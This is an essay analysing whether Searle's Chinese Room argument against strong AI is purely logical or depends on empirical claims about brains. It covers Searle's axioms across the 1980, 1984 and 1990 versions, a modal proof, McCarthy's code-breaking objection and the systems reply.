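# Is Searle's Chinese Room argument purely logical, or does it depend on claims about the brain?

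## The Chinese Room and the arguments built on it

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and produces answers that pass for a native speaker's without understanding them. Searle concluded that no computer understands a language merely because it runs a program, and he also drew conclusions about how brains produce minds. Neuroscience could overturn the conclusion about computers only if that conclusion depends on a claim about brains, in which case it is no more secure than the evidence for that claim.

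### The room

Searle gives the plainest version of the thought experiment in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (*Scientific American*, January 1990). He imagines himself in a room with baskets full of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The symbols mean nothing to him, and the rules identify them by shape alone. One rule might tell him to put a squiggle-squiggle sign from the first basket next to a squoggle-squoggle sign from the second. People outside who read Chinese hand in small bunches of symbols, and he follows the rules to hand other bunches back. One bunch is a question about his favourite colour, and the bunch he returns means that he likes blue best but is also fond of green. He doesn't know what his answer means, or even that he was asked a question.

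Everything in the room has a counterpart in a computer. The rule book is the program, and the people who wrote it are the programmers. The baskets are the database, the incoming bunches are questions, the outgoing bunches are answers, and Searle himself is the computer. He stipulates that the rules are good enough to make his answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so he passes the Turing test for Chinese. In the version of mathematician Alan Turing's test that Searle uses, a machine has a mental ability if an expert cannot tell its performance from that of a human who has the ability. But Searle understands no Chinese and cannot learn any, because nothing in the baskets or the rule book connects a shape with a meaning. He reasons that if running the program does not make him understand Chinese, it does not make any other digital computer understand Chinese either, since the computer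 has nothing that he lacks.

The idea of a human running a program by hand predates Searle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Turing, who in 1948 described a chess program for a "paper machine", a set of English instructions that an operator could follow without knowing the game. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Searle's room, unlike the stadium, has a single occupant who carries out every step himself and can therefore report whether he understands.

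### Schank's program

Searle first aimed the Chinese Room argument at SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program built by Roger Schank's group at Yale in the 1970s that answered questions about short stories. Bower (1979) explains a script as the memory structure that holds a person's general knowledge of a routine, such as riding a bus or visiting a dentist. SAM had a script for restaurants.

Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975) includes a sample story and SAM's answers to questions about it. John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. He orders lobster, gets quick service, leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't say that John ate or mention a bill, but SAM answered "Lobster" when asked what John ate and "John" when asked who paid the bill. It did this by matching the story's sentences against the script and joining them into a causal chain, in which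 each state makes the next action possible and each action brings about the next state. It used the script to fill in any steps the story skipped. To answer "why" questions, SAM used a small hierarchy of goals, with eating at the top, ordering and paying below it, and getting a menu lower still. When asked why the hostess gave John a menu, it moved up from getting the menu to ordering, and answered that John could then order.

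Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used a story like Lehnert's, but with a hamburger instead of lobster. A man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, though this isn't stated in the story, and Schank's machines could give similar answers.

The 1980 version of the room follows the layout of such a program more closely than the later version does. Searle receives three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for correlating them. Unknown to him, the people outside call these batches a script, a story and questions. They also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those as well. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he answers in English by knowing what the words mean and in Chinese by matching shapes. The English stories give the reader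 a clear case of understanding to compare with the Chinese one.

According to Searle, enthusiasts for such programs claimed that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. He added in a note that he was not attributing either claim to Schank, although Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, had described SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand". He thought the Chinese Room refuted the first claim, but he was more guarded about the second. He conceded that he had not disproved the idea that a person who understands English is also just manipulating symbols, and said only that nobody had given a reason to believe it. He wrote that the same reasoning would apply beyond SAM, to any simulation of mental phenomena on a Turing machine, Turing's abstract model of a computer.

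### Strong AI

Searle attacked what he called "strong AI", the thesis that running the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, is by itself enough for having a mind. He summed it up in a slogan he took to be common among its supporters: the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware. He did not object to "weak AI", the cautious view that computer models are useful for studying the mind, much as they are for studying the weather.

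Strong AI, as Searle defined it, holds that a computer running the right program *must* have thoughts, because there is nothing more to thinking than running such a program. He insisted that the weaker view, that such a computer *might* have thoughts for all anyone knows, does not count as strong AI. If strong AI is true, the material a computer is made of makes no difference. The same program can have very different implementations, meaning that it can be physically run in very different material systems. Searle liked to mention a computer made from old beer cans, wires and windmills, which, according to strong AI, would have a mind if it ran the right program.

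Functionalism, a broader doctrine in the philosophy of mind, lies behind strong AI. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, and that the material that plays the role is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such states to a doorstop, which is a doorstop because of what it does, not what it is made of. Functionalists who add that these roles are computational hold a computational theory of mind, the form of functionalism that the Chinese Room argument most directly challenges.

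### Three arguments with one name

Philosophers use "the Chinese Room argument" for several pieces of reasoning that have different premises. The simplest is the room itself, which serves as a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out as a reduction to absurdity, roughly like this:

- Strong AI implies that some program C for conversing in Chinese would give an understanding of Chinese to every system that ran it.
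- Searle could run C and still not understand Chinese.
- Therefore strong AI is false.

One exception is enough to defeat a claim about every system. But strong AI implies only that *some* program would be sufficient, so the exception has to work for whichever program its defenders pick. Searle says he can have any formal program they like and still understand nothing. Because the premise about Searle uses the word "could", it requires only that running the program without understanding be possible, not that anyone actually do it. Much will depend on what kind of possibility this is.

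The argument from syntax leaves the man and his baskets behind and works with general statements. Syntax is the formal side of symbols, that is, their shapes and the rules for handling them without regard to meaning. Semantics, in Searle's use, is the meaning or mental content that a thinker attaches to symbols. In 1990 Searle set the argument out as follows:

- **Axiom 1.** Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
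- **Axiom 2.** Human minds have semantics, in the form of mental contents.
- **Axiom 3.** "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics."
- **Conclusion 1.** A program is neither constitutive of a mind nor sufficient for one.

Searle supports axiom 1 by pointing to how Turing specified his machines, with rules such as printing a 0, moving one square to the left and erasing a 1. These rules do not depend on what the 0 or the 1 stands for. Axiom 2 concerns intentionality, the property of being about something. When Searle thinks about the last presidential election, certain words go through his mind, and they are about the election only because he attaches meanings to them. Searle regards axiom 3 as a logical truth and says that the room demonstrated it.

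Searle argues that a program, considered as a program, supplies only syntax, while having a mind involves semantics. He holds that syntax does not guarantee semantics, and concludes that a system could have everything a program supplies and still lack something a mind requires. He denies both that syntax is sufficient for semantics and that it is constitutive of semantics. X is sufficient for Y if X guarantees Y, and constitutive of Y if Y consists in X. For example, being a grandmother is sufficient for being a parent, but it is not what being a parent consists in.

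None of these four lines mentions brains. Axiom 2 refers to human minds but not to what produces them. The conclusion is also narrower than commonly thought. Searle denied having shown that machines cannot think, because he considered brains to be machines that think. He also did not claim to have shown that only living tissue can think, and in 1990 he described that question as "up for grabs".

The argument from brains begins when he adds one more premise:

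- **Axiom 4.** "Brains cause minds."
- **Conclusion 2.** Any other system that could cause minds "would have to have causal powers (at least) equivalent to those of brains".
- **Conclusion 3.** An artificial brain, or any other artefact with mental phenomena, "would have to be able to duplicate the specific causal powers of brains", and running a formal program would not by itself achieve this.
- **Conclusion 4.** Human brains cannot give rise to mental states "solely by virtue of running a computer program".

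"Causal powers" is Searle's phrase for whatever it is in brains that produces mental states. He treats conclusion 2 as trivial and illustrates it with engines. To drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does, an electric motor must deliver at least as much power, whatever its mechanism. Conclusion 3 combines that point with conclusion 1. Conclusion 4 follows from conclusion 1 and axiom 4. Brains cause minds, and a program alone would not be enough to do so, so brains must be doing something besides running one. Conclusions 3 and 4 therefore depend on the argument from syntax, which itself makes no use of axiom 4.

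### From 1980 to 1990

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the 1980 article with commentaries by other researchers, 26 by Searle's later count and 27 by the Stanford Encyclopedia's. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* for the article include a second round of discussion in the same journal in 1982, with Searle's "The Chinese room revisited". Searle (1984) first laid out the numbered premises in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his book *Minds, Brains and Science*. The book grew out of his Reith Lectures of the same year, according to EBSCO's *Minds, Brains, and Science by John R. Searle*. The *Scientific American* article followed in January 1990, alongside a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, "Could a Machine Think?".

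Most of the statements survive from one version to the next, but their numbers change.

| Statement, in short | 1980 | 1984 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains cause minds | Proposition 1 | Premise 1 | Axiom 4 |
| Programs are purely formal | In the text, without a number | Premise 3 | Axiom 1 |
| Minds have contents | In the text, without a number | Premise 4 | Axiom 2 |
| Syntax is not enough for semantics | In the text, without a number | Premise 2 | Axiom 3 |
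| A program is not enough for a mind | Proposition 2 | Conclusion 1 | Conclusion 1 |
| Brains do not produce minds just by running a program | Proposition 3 | Conclusion 2 | Conclusion 4 |
| Other causes of minds need powers equal to the brain's | Proposition 4 | Conclusion 3 | Conclusion 2 |
| An artefact needs those powers, not just a program | Proposition 5 | Conclusion 4 | Conclusion 3 |

In 1980 Searle wrote about intentionality where he later wrote about minds. He opened his abstract with the proposition about brains, which he called "an empirical fact". Next came the proposition that programs are not sufficient, which he said the paper's main argument tried to establish by using the room. In 1984 the statement about brains still came first, but Searle said that conclusion 1 follows from the other three premises. By 1990 he had moved the statement about brains to fourth place and introduced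 it only after drawing conclusion 1. The 1990 syntax premise is also slightly stronger, because it adds "constitutive" to the 1984 version's "not sufficient".

The older order still affects how people describe the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says that the original version rests on two key claims, that brains cause minds and that syntax does not suffice for semantics. This is a fair description of the full argument, but the case against strong AI alone does not need the claim that brains cause minds, since Searle does not use it to derive conclusion 1.

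### What "logical" and "not sufficient" can mean

Whether an argument is purely logical depends on two things that are easy to confuse: whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and how we know the premises. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A premise is knowable a priori if reasoning and a grasp of the concepts are enough to establish it, as with "no bachelor is married". It is empirical if someone has to observe the world to establish it, as with "the last train leaves at midnight".

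A valid argument can have empirical premises and an empirical conclusion. If the last train leaves at midnight and it is now one o'clock, it follows that the last train has gone, but we need a timetable and a clock to know that the premises are true. Searle's 1980 abstract has this structure. He calls proposition 3, on how brains produce intentionality, "a strict logical consequence" of propositions 1 and 2, and of those two he labels proposition 1 empirical. An argument that doesn't depend on science therefore needs premises that are knowable a priori as well as a valid step.

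The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous. Running a program is sufficient for having a mind if, necessarily, whatever runs the program has a mind, so to deny this is to say that something could run the program without having a mind. "Necessarily" and "could" have at least three senses here.

A claim is *logically necessary* if denying it is a contradiction. For example, it is logically necessary that if every shop in a street is shut, then the baker's shop in that street is shut.

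Something is *metaphysically necessary* if it could not be otherwise, given what things are. The standard example is that water is H₂O. Someone in 1700 who thought water contained no hydrogen was not contradicting himself, and it took chemists to show that he was wrong. But given that water is H₂O, a liquid without hydrogen would not be water, even if it looked and tasted just like it. So metaphysical necessities can be discovered empirically.

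Something is *nomologically necessary* if it cannot be otherwise given the laws of nature. For example, a dropped cup must fall. If it hovered instead, that would involve no contradiction, and it would still be a cup, but it would violate those laws.

On the usual view, whatever the laws of nature allow is metaphysically possible, and whatever is metaphysically possible is free of contradiction, but the reverse is not true in either case. "Not sufficient" is therefore the weakest claim in the logical sense and the strongest in the nomological sense. Letting go of a cup in a kitchen is not logically sufficient for its falling, but it is nomologically sufficient, so the logical point is no reason to expect the cup to stay up. Similarly, being water is metaphysically but not logically sufficient for containing hydrogen.

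Conclusion 1 can therefore be read in three ways. In the logical sense, one can describe, without contradiction, a system that runs the program and has no mind. Minds could still just be running programs, in the way that water is H₂O, without anyone having discovered this yet. In the metaphysical sense, such a system really could exist. This rules out the identity, but there could still be a law of nature by which every system that runs the right program acquires a mind. Only the nomological sense also rules out such a law, because it requires a counterexample that could exist in a world with the same physics and biology as ours.

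## Searle's case that the argument is logical

Searle holds that the argument from syntax depends only on definitions and concepts, so that no discovery about brains or computers could overturn conclusion 1. Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, the second of his Reith Lectures on BBC radio, called the conclusion "a purely formal, or logical, result". He told his listeners not to wait for a technological wonder to settle the matter, because the refutation depends on how a digital computer is defined. A faster computer with a cleverer program is still running a program, so if we know from the definitions that running a program is not enough for a mind, better engineering makes no difference.

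In 1980 Searle wrote that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different stuff from ours. He called that an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. He left it to scientists to find out which materials can produce a mind, but denied that scientific findings bear on whether a program can do so by itself.

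### The status of each premise

In his 1984 lecture, Searle listed his premises and said what kind of truth he took each one to be. The table shows these labels alongside his remarks in the 1980 and 1990 articles, using the 1990 numbering.

| Premise | 1980 | 1984 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1: programs are formal | No label | "true by definition" | States "the formal character of a computer program" |
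| Axiom 2: minds have contents | No label | "an obvious fact about how our minds work" | A reminder of an "obvious fact" |
| Axiom 3: syntax is not enough for semantics | No label; the room has to show that programs are not enough | "a conceptual truth" | "a logical truth" |
| Axiom 4: brains cause minds | "an empirical fact" | "a fact about how the world works" | A "matter of fact" |

Searle gives brief reasons for his 1984 labels. He says that having a purely formal definition is part of what we mean by a program, and that the premise about syntax and semantics only spells out the difference between what is formal and what has content. Axiom 4 is the only premise for which he cites laboratory findings. In 1990 he pointed out that a peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, and that this causes some kinds of thirst.

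Searle's account of why axiom 3 is true changed over time. In 1980 the room was supposed to show that someone could run the program without understanding. By 1984 he used it only to "remind us of a fact that we knew all along". In 1990 he said both that the room demonstrated axiom 3 and that axiom 3 is, "at one level", true by definition. Doubts about what happens in the room matter a great deal if the room has to establish axiom 3, but they don't weaken the argument if the axiom is true by definition and the room only illustrates it.

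Searle first says that Axiom 2 (mental states have contents) is true "by definition", but later in the same lecture he calls it an obvious fact about how our minds work. This difference will matter for the proof.

Searle continued to call axiom 3 a logical truth in later work. In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he said that the argument "rests on the simple logical truth" that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it. He reused the text of the address in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). The address also introduced, as a separate argument, the claim that computation depends on an observer.

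Searle worded the argument less tidily in 2010, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He first repeats that programs are syntactical, that minds have contents, and that syntax does not give us contents. He then offers to put the point "slightly more technically". He says we can specify which systems run the same program without mentioning what they are made of, and that such a specification leaves out the brain's specific biological powers to cause thought. This is a different argument, because it shows that a program is not enough only if minds depend on those powers, which is a claim about biology.

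Searle makes a similar slip in 1984. Just after calling conclusion 1 a purely formal result, he lists what his opponents already accept, and includes the biological fact that brain processes cause mental states. He had derived the conclusion without that fact a few sentences earlier. Readers who think the whole argument depends on the brain can therefore cite Searle's own words, but checking the derivation settles the matter.

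### A proof from axioms 1 to 3

Searle's axioms are slogans, and a proof needs something more exact. Call a condition "purely formal" if a system meets it just by going through the right steps with symbols that it tells apart by shape, whatever the symbols mean and whatever the system is made of. The premises then become:

- **Axiom 1.** For every program P, running P is a purely formal condition.
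- **Axiom 2.** Necessarily, whatever has a mind has semantics.
- **Axiom 3.** For every purely formal condition, something could meet it and lack semantics.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any program P. By axiom 1, running P is a purely formal condition.
2. By axiom 3, there is a possible situation in which something runs P and lacks semantics.
3. By axiom 2, whatever has a mind in that situation has semantics. The thing that runs P has no semantics, so it has no mind.
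4. Something could therefore run P and have no mind, which means that P is not sufficient for a mind.

In modal logic, □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly". Let Rx mean that x runs P, Sx that x has semantics, and Mx that x has a mind. Axioms 1 and 3 give ◇∃x(Rx ∧ ¬Sx), and axiom 2 is □∀x(Mx → Sx). Together these entail ◇∃x(Rx ∧ ¬Mx). P could be any program, so the result holds for all programs. It also establishes the other half of conclusion 1, because if having a mind consisted in running P, everything that ran P would have a mind, and step 4 rules that out.

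The argument from syntax is therefore valid in this form, but this form is stronger than Searle's wording. In *Notes for Chinese Room symposium*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1990) was right that the axioms "don't have a unique interpretation", and on some natural readings the conclusion does not follow.

Axiom 2 is the clearest case. The proof needs every mind to have contents (semantics), but Searle wrote only that *human* minds do. Suppose that everything that runs P has a mind, but that some of these minds, all of them in machines, have no contents. All three axioms would still be true, but conclusion 1 would be false. Every mind has contents if minds have them by definition, but a fact about how human minds work wouldn't establish that machine minds have contents too.

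In a note to his 1980 article, Searle says that beliefs, desires and intentions are about things, but that undirected forms of anxiety and depression are not. This is a reason to doubt that having a mind requires semantics, since a creature with only undirected moods would seem to have a mind without it. Replacing "has a mind" with "understands Chinese" throughout the proof avoids the problem, because nobody understands a language without attaching meanings to its words. The narrower conclusion is still enough to refute strong AI, which implies that a computer with the right program understands Chinese in the same sense that people do.

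Searle's proof works only if Axiom 3, "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics", means that no formal condition is enough for meaning. The axiom could also be read more weakly, as saying that some symbol handling goes on without meaning, as when someone sorts playing cards by suit. Defenders of strong AI accept the weak reading but claim that some very special program is enough for meaning. Searle intended the strong reading, since he wrote in 1980 that "for any program you like" something could run it and have no mental states. But the strong reading is much less obviously a matter of definition than the weak one. Axiom 1 also moves from programs to the running of programs, a step that some critics dispute.

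Finally, "necessarily" in axiom 2 and "could" in axiom 3 have to match. If axiom 2 were only a law of nature, while axiom 3 meant that a system with the program and no semantics involves no contradiction, the system in step 2 might exist only in a world with different laws. A mind could lack semantics in that world, so step 3 would fail. If axiom 2 is instead true by definition, it holds in every possible situation, and the conclusion is as strong as axiom 3. This limits what Searle can get from definitions, because they most directly show what we can describe without contradiction. They leave room for a discovery about what minds are, like the discovery that water is H₂O.

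### What Searle says he proved

Searle included four clarifications about the scope of the argument in his 1990 article, partly because he thought the Churchlands had misunderstood the issue.

1. He has not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. Anything that a computer can simulate also fits the description "computer", and computers can simulate brains at some level. Brains are therefore computers in a trivial sense, and they think.
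2. He has not tried to show that only biological systems can think. We might find other thinking systems in the universe or build some ourselves.
3. Strong AI is the thesis that a computer with the right program *must* think, not that it might.
4. He has tried to refute that thesis. A program is purely a matter of formal symbol manipulation, and we know "independently" that this does not guarantee meaning.

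The 1984 lecture gives a more extreme example of the trivial sense described in the first clarification. The pen on Searle's desk also counts as a digital computer, because we can describe it as running the very boring program "Stay there." Describing thinking things as computers in this sense doesn't support strong AI, however many of them we can describe that way.

These limits fit the proof. Step 4 establishes only that something could run P and have no mind, leaving open whether any particular computer has one. In 1990 Searle accepted that real computers give off heat and a humming noise, and he said there is no logically compelling reason why they could not give off consciousness as well. He considered the idea scientifically out of the question, but said the Chinese Room argument was not supposed to refute it. Someone who thinks a certain computer is conscious because of its hardware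 can still accept conclusion 1.

Searle did not always keep within these limits. In 1980 he wrote that a programmed computer understands what a car or an adding machine understands, "namely, exactly nothing", and he ended the 1990 article by saying that the computer "doesn't even get started". Conclusion 1 does not support either remark. If a program does not guarantee understanding, it follows only that a computer running it might lack understanding. To conclude that the computer does lack it, Searle has to add that nothing else in the machine produces understanding. That is very plausible for Schank's computer at Yale, but it is a factual claim about the machine that cannot be established by logic alone.

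### Taking the brain out of the argument

No step of the proof uses axiom 4, so conclusion 1 follows even if axiom 4 is false. Aristotle thought that the heart, not the brain, was the organ of sensation. If he had been right, and the heart also did our thinking, steps 1 to 4 would still stand, as they would if an immaterial soul did our thinking. In either case, something could run the program and lack a mind, provided that axioms 1 to 3 are true.

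The argument from brains, by contrast, fails if hearts or souls, rather than brains, produce minds. Conclusion 4, for example, is that brains do not produce minds solely by running a program, but in that case the brain has no mind-producing process for the conclusion to describe. Similarly, anyone who rejects the empirical proposition about brains has no reason to accept proposition 3 of the 1980 version.

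A harder test is to suppose that neuroscientists announce that brains produce minds simply by running a certain program. Searle already says that brains run any number of programs, but if running this one were enough to produce a mind, everything that ran it would have a mind, which contradicts conclusion 1. He has to reply that no experiment could show that running the program is enough. An experiment might show that thinking and the program always occur together in people, but it could not show that the program would be enough in anything else, because another system could run it and have no semantics.

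The reply is good if axiom 3 is a logical truth, because no experiment can refute a logical truth. Otherwise, the neuroscientists' results might be evidence against the axiom. Axiom 3 therefore mostly determines whether we can know the remaining premises without observation.

### Chinese, chess or the stock market

Searle admitted that he had not spent much time arguing for axiom 3. When the Churchlands accused him of begging the question, he replied that he took it to be a logical truth, and that anyone who tries to imagine the opposite will run into inconsistencies. His attempt to show this is the closest he comes in the 1990 article to arguing for axiom 3 without relying on the man's failure to understand.

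Searle begins by supposing that some undetectable Chinese thinking is going on in the room, and asks what makes the handling of symbols into thoughts with *Chinese* contents. One answer might be that the programmers spoke Chinese and designed the program to process Chinese information. But suppose the man in the room decides to treat the symbols as moves in a game of chess, and someone looking in through the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. The shapes and rules are still the same, and there is no limit to the number of further interpretations. Searle asks whether the system is now "giving off" Chinese semantics, chess semantics or both. He concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

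The underlying reasoning is that if syntax were enough to fix semantics, any two systems with the same syntax would have the same semantics. But the same syntax can go with many different meanings, so syntax is not enough.

For example, suppose we are given two marks, each either # or \*, and follow the rule of writing # if both are # and \* otherwise. If # stands for "true" and \* for "false", the rule computes "and", since the result is true only when both inputs are true. If # stands for "false" and \* for "true", the same rule computes "or", since the result is false only when both inputs are false. Both readings fit every case, so further study of the marks will not help us choose between them.

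This is a strong argument against the idea that symbols carry their meanings in their shapes, but it is weaker as a proof that axiom 3 is a logical truth. Searle promised an inconsistency but produced a question, and a defender of strong AI can answer that the semantics is Chinese and the chess reading is a mistake. An eavesdropper might likewise mistake a conversation about hamburgers for a coded report of a chess game, but the speakers are still talking about hamburgers. The fact that outsiders can assign several meanings to a system does not show that it has none of its own, unless we also assume that a system running a program has only the meanings outsiders assign, which is very close to assuming axiom 3 itself.

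### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that the passage about chess and the stock market was also false. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1990) calls axiom 3 vague because it is unclear what Searle means by "semantics" and "sufficient for". To find out, he turns to the passage, which he takes to imply that a Chinese text reporting a conversation could also be a chess report or a stock-market prediction in some other language. This claim has nothing to do with brains, and McCarthy proposes to test it, writing that Searle had, perhaps inadvertently, made a statement "capable of being empirically tested".

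McCarthy's main evidence comes from code-breaking. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter throughout the message. McCarthy says an English message in such a cipher generally has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters, a length cryptographers call the unicity distance. If long texts allowed many readings, these ciphers would often have several solutions. He expected the unicity distance to be longer for Chinese, but no more than a few hundred characters.

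A rough calculation for English gives a figure close to McCarthy's 20 letters. There are 26!, or about 2⁸⁸, ways of pairing the letters of the alphabet with each other. A letter picked at random from 26 carries about 4.7 bits, but McCarthy puts the information content of written English at about one bit per letter, because so much of it is predictable. Each extra letter of the message therefore removes about 3.7 bits of uncertainty about the key, which cuts the number of wrong keys that still give readable English by a factor of about 13. Dividing 88 by 3.7 gives about 24 letters.

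McCarthy also explains why a rival reading fails. Someone who wants to read a Chinese conversation as a stock-market prediction might decide that the character for "dog" means IBM. He may find meanings for the other characters that make sense of the whole sentence. But when the character for "dog" appears again, it has to mean IBM again, next to other characters whose meanings he has already partly fixed. After a few more sentences he has no choices left. McCarthy adds that children could not learn their first language if what they heard had equally good alternative readings.

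The letter ends with a challenge to take a page of conversation from a Chinese novel and devise a language in which the same page is a stock-market prediction. An earlier draft (McCarthy 1989) suggested other tests. In one, Searle gets a chapter of a Chinese novel and a Chinese-English dictionary, and has to alter the dictionary so that the chapter still makes sense but means something quite different. McCarthy expected him to manage this only for words that occur a few times. In another, readers would have to tell apart a conversation, a chess game and some stock-market quotations in a Taiwanese newspaper. McCarthy never filled in the texts, and his figures for how quickly people would solve the problem are jokes.

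McCarthy has a good case against Searle's remark that there is no limit to the number of interpretations. The remark is true but trivial if any assignment of meanings counts, even one that turns the text into nonsense. But if the result has to make sense in a language people could learn, a long text has few rival interpretations, and perhaps none. A rival is even harder to find for the Chinese room, because it has to fit every answer the rule book would produce to every possible question, not just one page of conversation.

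But McCarthy also concedes that, according to the theory of algorithmic complexity, there could be a language in which the Chinese conversation is a stock-market prediction. Nobody could learn this language, because its description would almost certainly be as long as the text and would grow as the conversation went on, but that does not make it impossible. If axiom 3 is a claim about logical possibility, one rival reading, however complicated, is enough to show that the shapes and rules do not logically fix one meaning. The cryptographic evidence therefore does not refute axiom 3 in the sense in which Searle calls it a logical truth.

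The evidence is a bigger problem for Searle's argument for axiom 3. He wanted the question "Which semantics is the system giving off now?" to have no sensible answer. McCarthy can answer that it is the Chinese one, because no other reading is simple enough to take seriously. In the earlier draft, he extends this from texts to minds. Suppose a scientist matches parts of a Chinese-speaking program's memory with beliefs and goals, so that most of what the system does makes sense as an attempt to get what it wants. McCarthy thought that a substantially different match that worked equally well was about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. He considered it optional to say that the system "really has" those beliefs, but added that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to each other.

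Searle could accept all of this and still deny that the system understands anything. A cipher has a unique solution for someone who already knows English and knows that the message is in English. The solver supplies the language and uses the message only to pick the words. Similarly, the scientist already knows what beliefs and goals are. If there is one best interpretation, an interpreter could find it, but Searle's question was whether the symbols mean anything to the system itself. McCarthy answers with a version of the systems reply, in which the man, by following the rules, creates a second mind that knows Chinese even though he does not.

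In his symposium notes, McCarthy adds a rule that Searle had left out, which forbids the person in the room from using code-breaking to translate the symbols into English. McCarthy evidently thought that a determined person could otherwise work out what some of the symbols mean, whereas Searle says that the system he describes offers no way to learn any of their meanings. Searle probably claimed too much here, but this does not affect his argument, because a person who cracked the code would do it by looking for patterns and drawing on what he knows about conversations, and neither of these is a step in the program.

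## Objections that the argument fails on logical grounds

Several critics agree with Searle that nobody needs to study the brain to judge his argument, but they think his reasoning fails. Most attack either his support for axiom 3 or his inference from the man in the room to everything else that might understand Chinese.

### What supports axiom 3

Searle calls axiom 3, that syntax is not enough for semantics, a logical truth, but he also says that the room demonstrates it. In *Searle's Chinese Box*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1997) objects that the thought experiment and the axiom depend on each other. Searle defends the axiom by pointing to the man who runs the program and understands nothing, but when critics question whether the man understands nothing, he points to the axiom. In a 1988 passage that Hauser quotes, Searle denies relying on an intuition about the man and again calls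 the story a reminder.

Using an example as a reminder isn't circular. A teacher can draw a square to remind pupils that its diagonals are equal, without claiming that the drawing proves it. But if a pupil doubts the fact, the teacher has to prove it, and Searle's critics do doubt axiom 3. To defend it as true by definition, Searle has to show that the meanings of the words rule out any program, however elaborate, being enough for meaning. People who think some program would be enough don't seem to be misusing the words. If he can't show that they are, he has to rely on the inference he draws from the room.

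Hauser also points out that if the thought experiment succeeds, Searle doesn't need axiom 3. If the man runs the right program and the symbols mean nothing to him, the program is not sufficient for semantics. Since minds have semantics (axiom 2), it is not sufficient for a mind either. Hauser finds it odd that Searle replaced this short, valid argument with a longer one that is invalid if axiom 3 is read weakly, to mean that some formal things lack meaning. He accepts that a modal version, similar to the earlier proof from axioms 1 to 3, is valid, but he rejects its first axiom because running a program is different from the program itself.

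The short argument depends entirely on what happens in the room, where the only person doesn't understand Chinese. Searle needs to infer from this one person's lack of understanding that running the program produces no understanding at all.

### From the man to the system

The most common answer to the argument is the systems reply, which Searle associated with Yale, where Schank worked. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only one part of a system that does, along with the rule book, the baskets of symbols and his notes. The philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Schank's group had not settled what was supposed to understand. In a 1978 paper, Schank attributed understanding to the computer in the title but to the program in the text.

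The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers Searle gave. He found it ridiculous that adding some bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could make something that does. He also thought the reply would put minds everywhere, since we can describe even a stomach as processing information. This second answer works against the view that any information processing is enough for a mind, but strong AI requires the right program, and a stomach doesn't answer questions in Chinese.

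Searle's main answer was to imagine that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the work in his head, and leaves the room. The man then contains the entire system, but he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Searle concluded that the system doesn't know either, because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland rejects both the original argument and the memorising version, without claiming that anything in the room understands Chinese. The original argument's premise is that no amount of symbol handling enables the man to understand Chinese, and its conclusion is that no amount of symbol handling by the man enables the system to understand it. Copeland objects only that the premise doesn't entail the conclusion. He compares the argument to saying that a company has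 never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner never has. He agrees with Searle that the usual systems reply begs the question, because its supporters simply assert that the system understands, and he thinks that Schank's SAM understood nothing.

The computer scientist Robert Damper (2004), in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, criticises a later version of this comparison, in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but his organisation might. Damper says that company law creates organisations that can own things, and that nothing similar happens in the room. Damper is right, but Copeland uses the comparison to show that the pattern of inference is unreliable, and one counterexample is enough for that. Some inferences with this pattern are still safe. For example, if no part of a chair is in Korea, the chair is not in Korea, because of how location works. Searle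 needs a comparable reason to think that if the man doesn't understand, the system doesn't either.

The memorising version is an attempt to provide one. Copeland says it becomes valid with two extra premises:

- The system is part of the man.
- If the man cannot understand Chinese, no part of him can.

Copeland calls the general form of the second premise the Part-Of principle. It says that if someone cannot do a thing, no part of them can do it. Searle never argues for this principle, and Copeland offers a counterexample. He imagines AI researchers imprinting a program on a small area of a man's cortex without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about the past and the future. Wires carry formulas in and proofs out, but the man understands none of it, so part of him can prove theorems that he can't.

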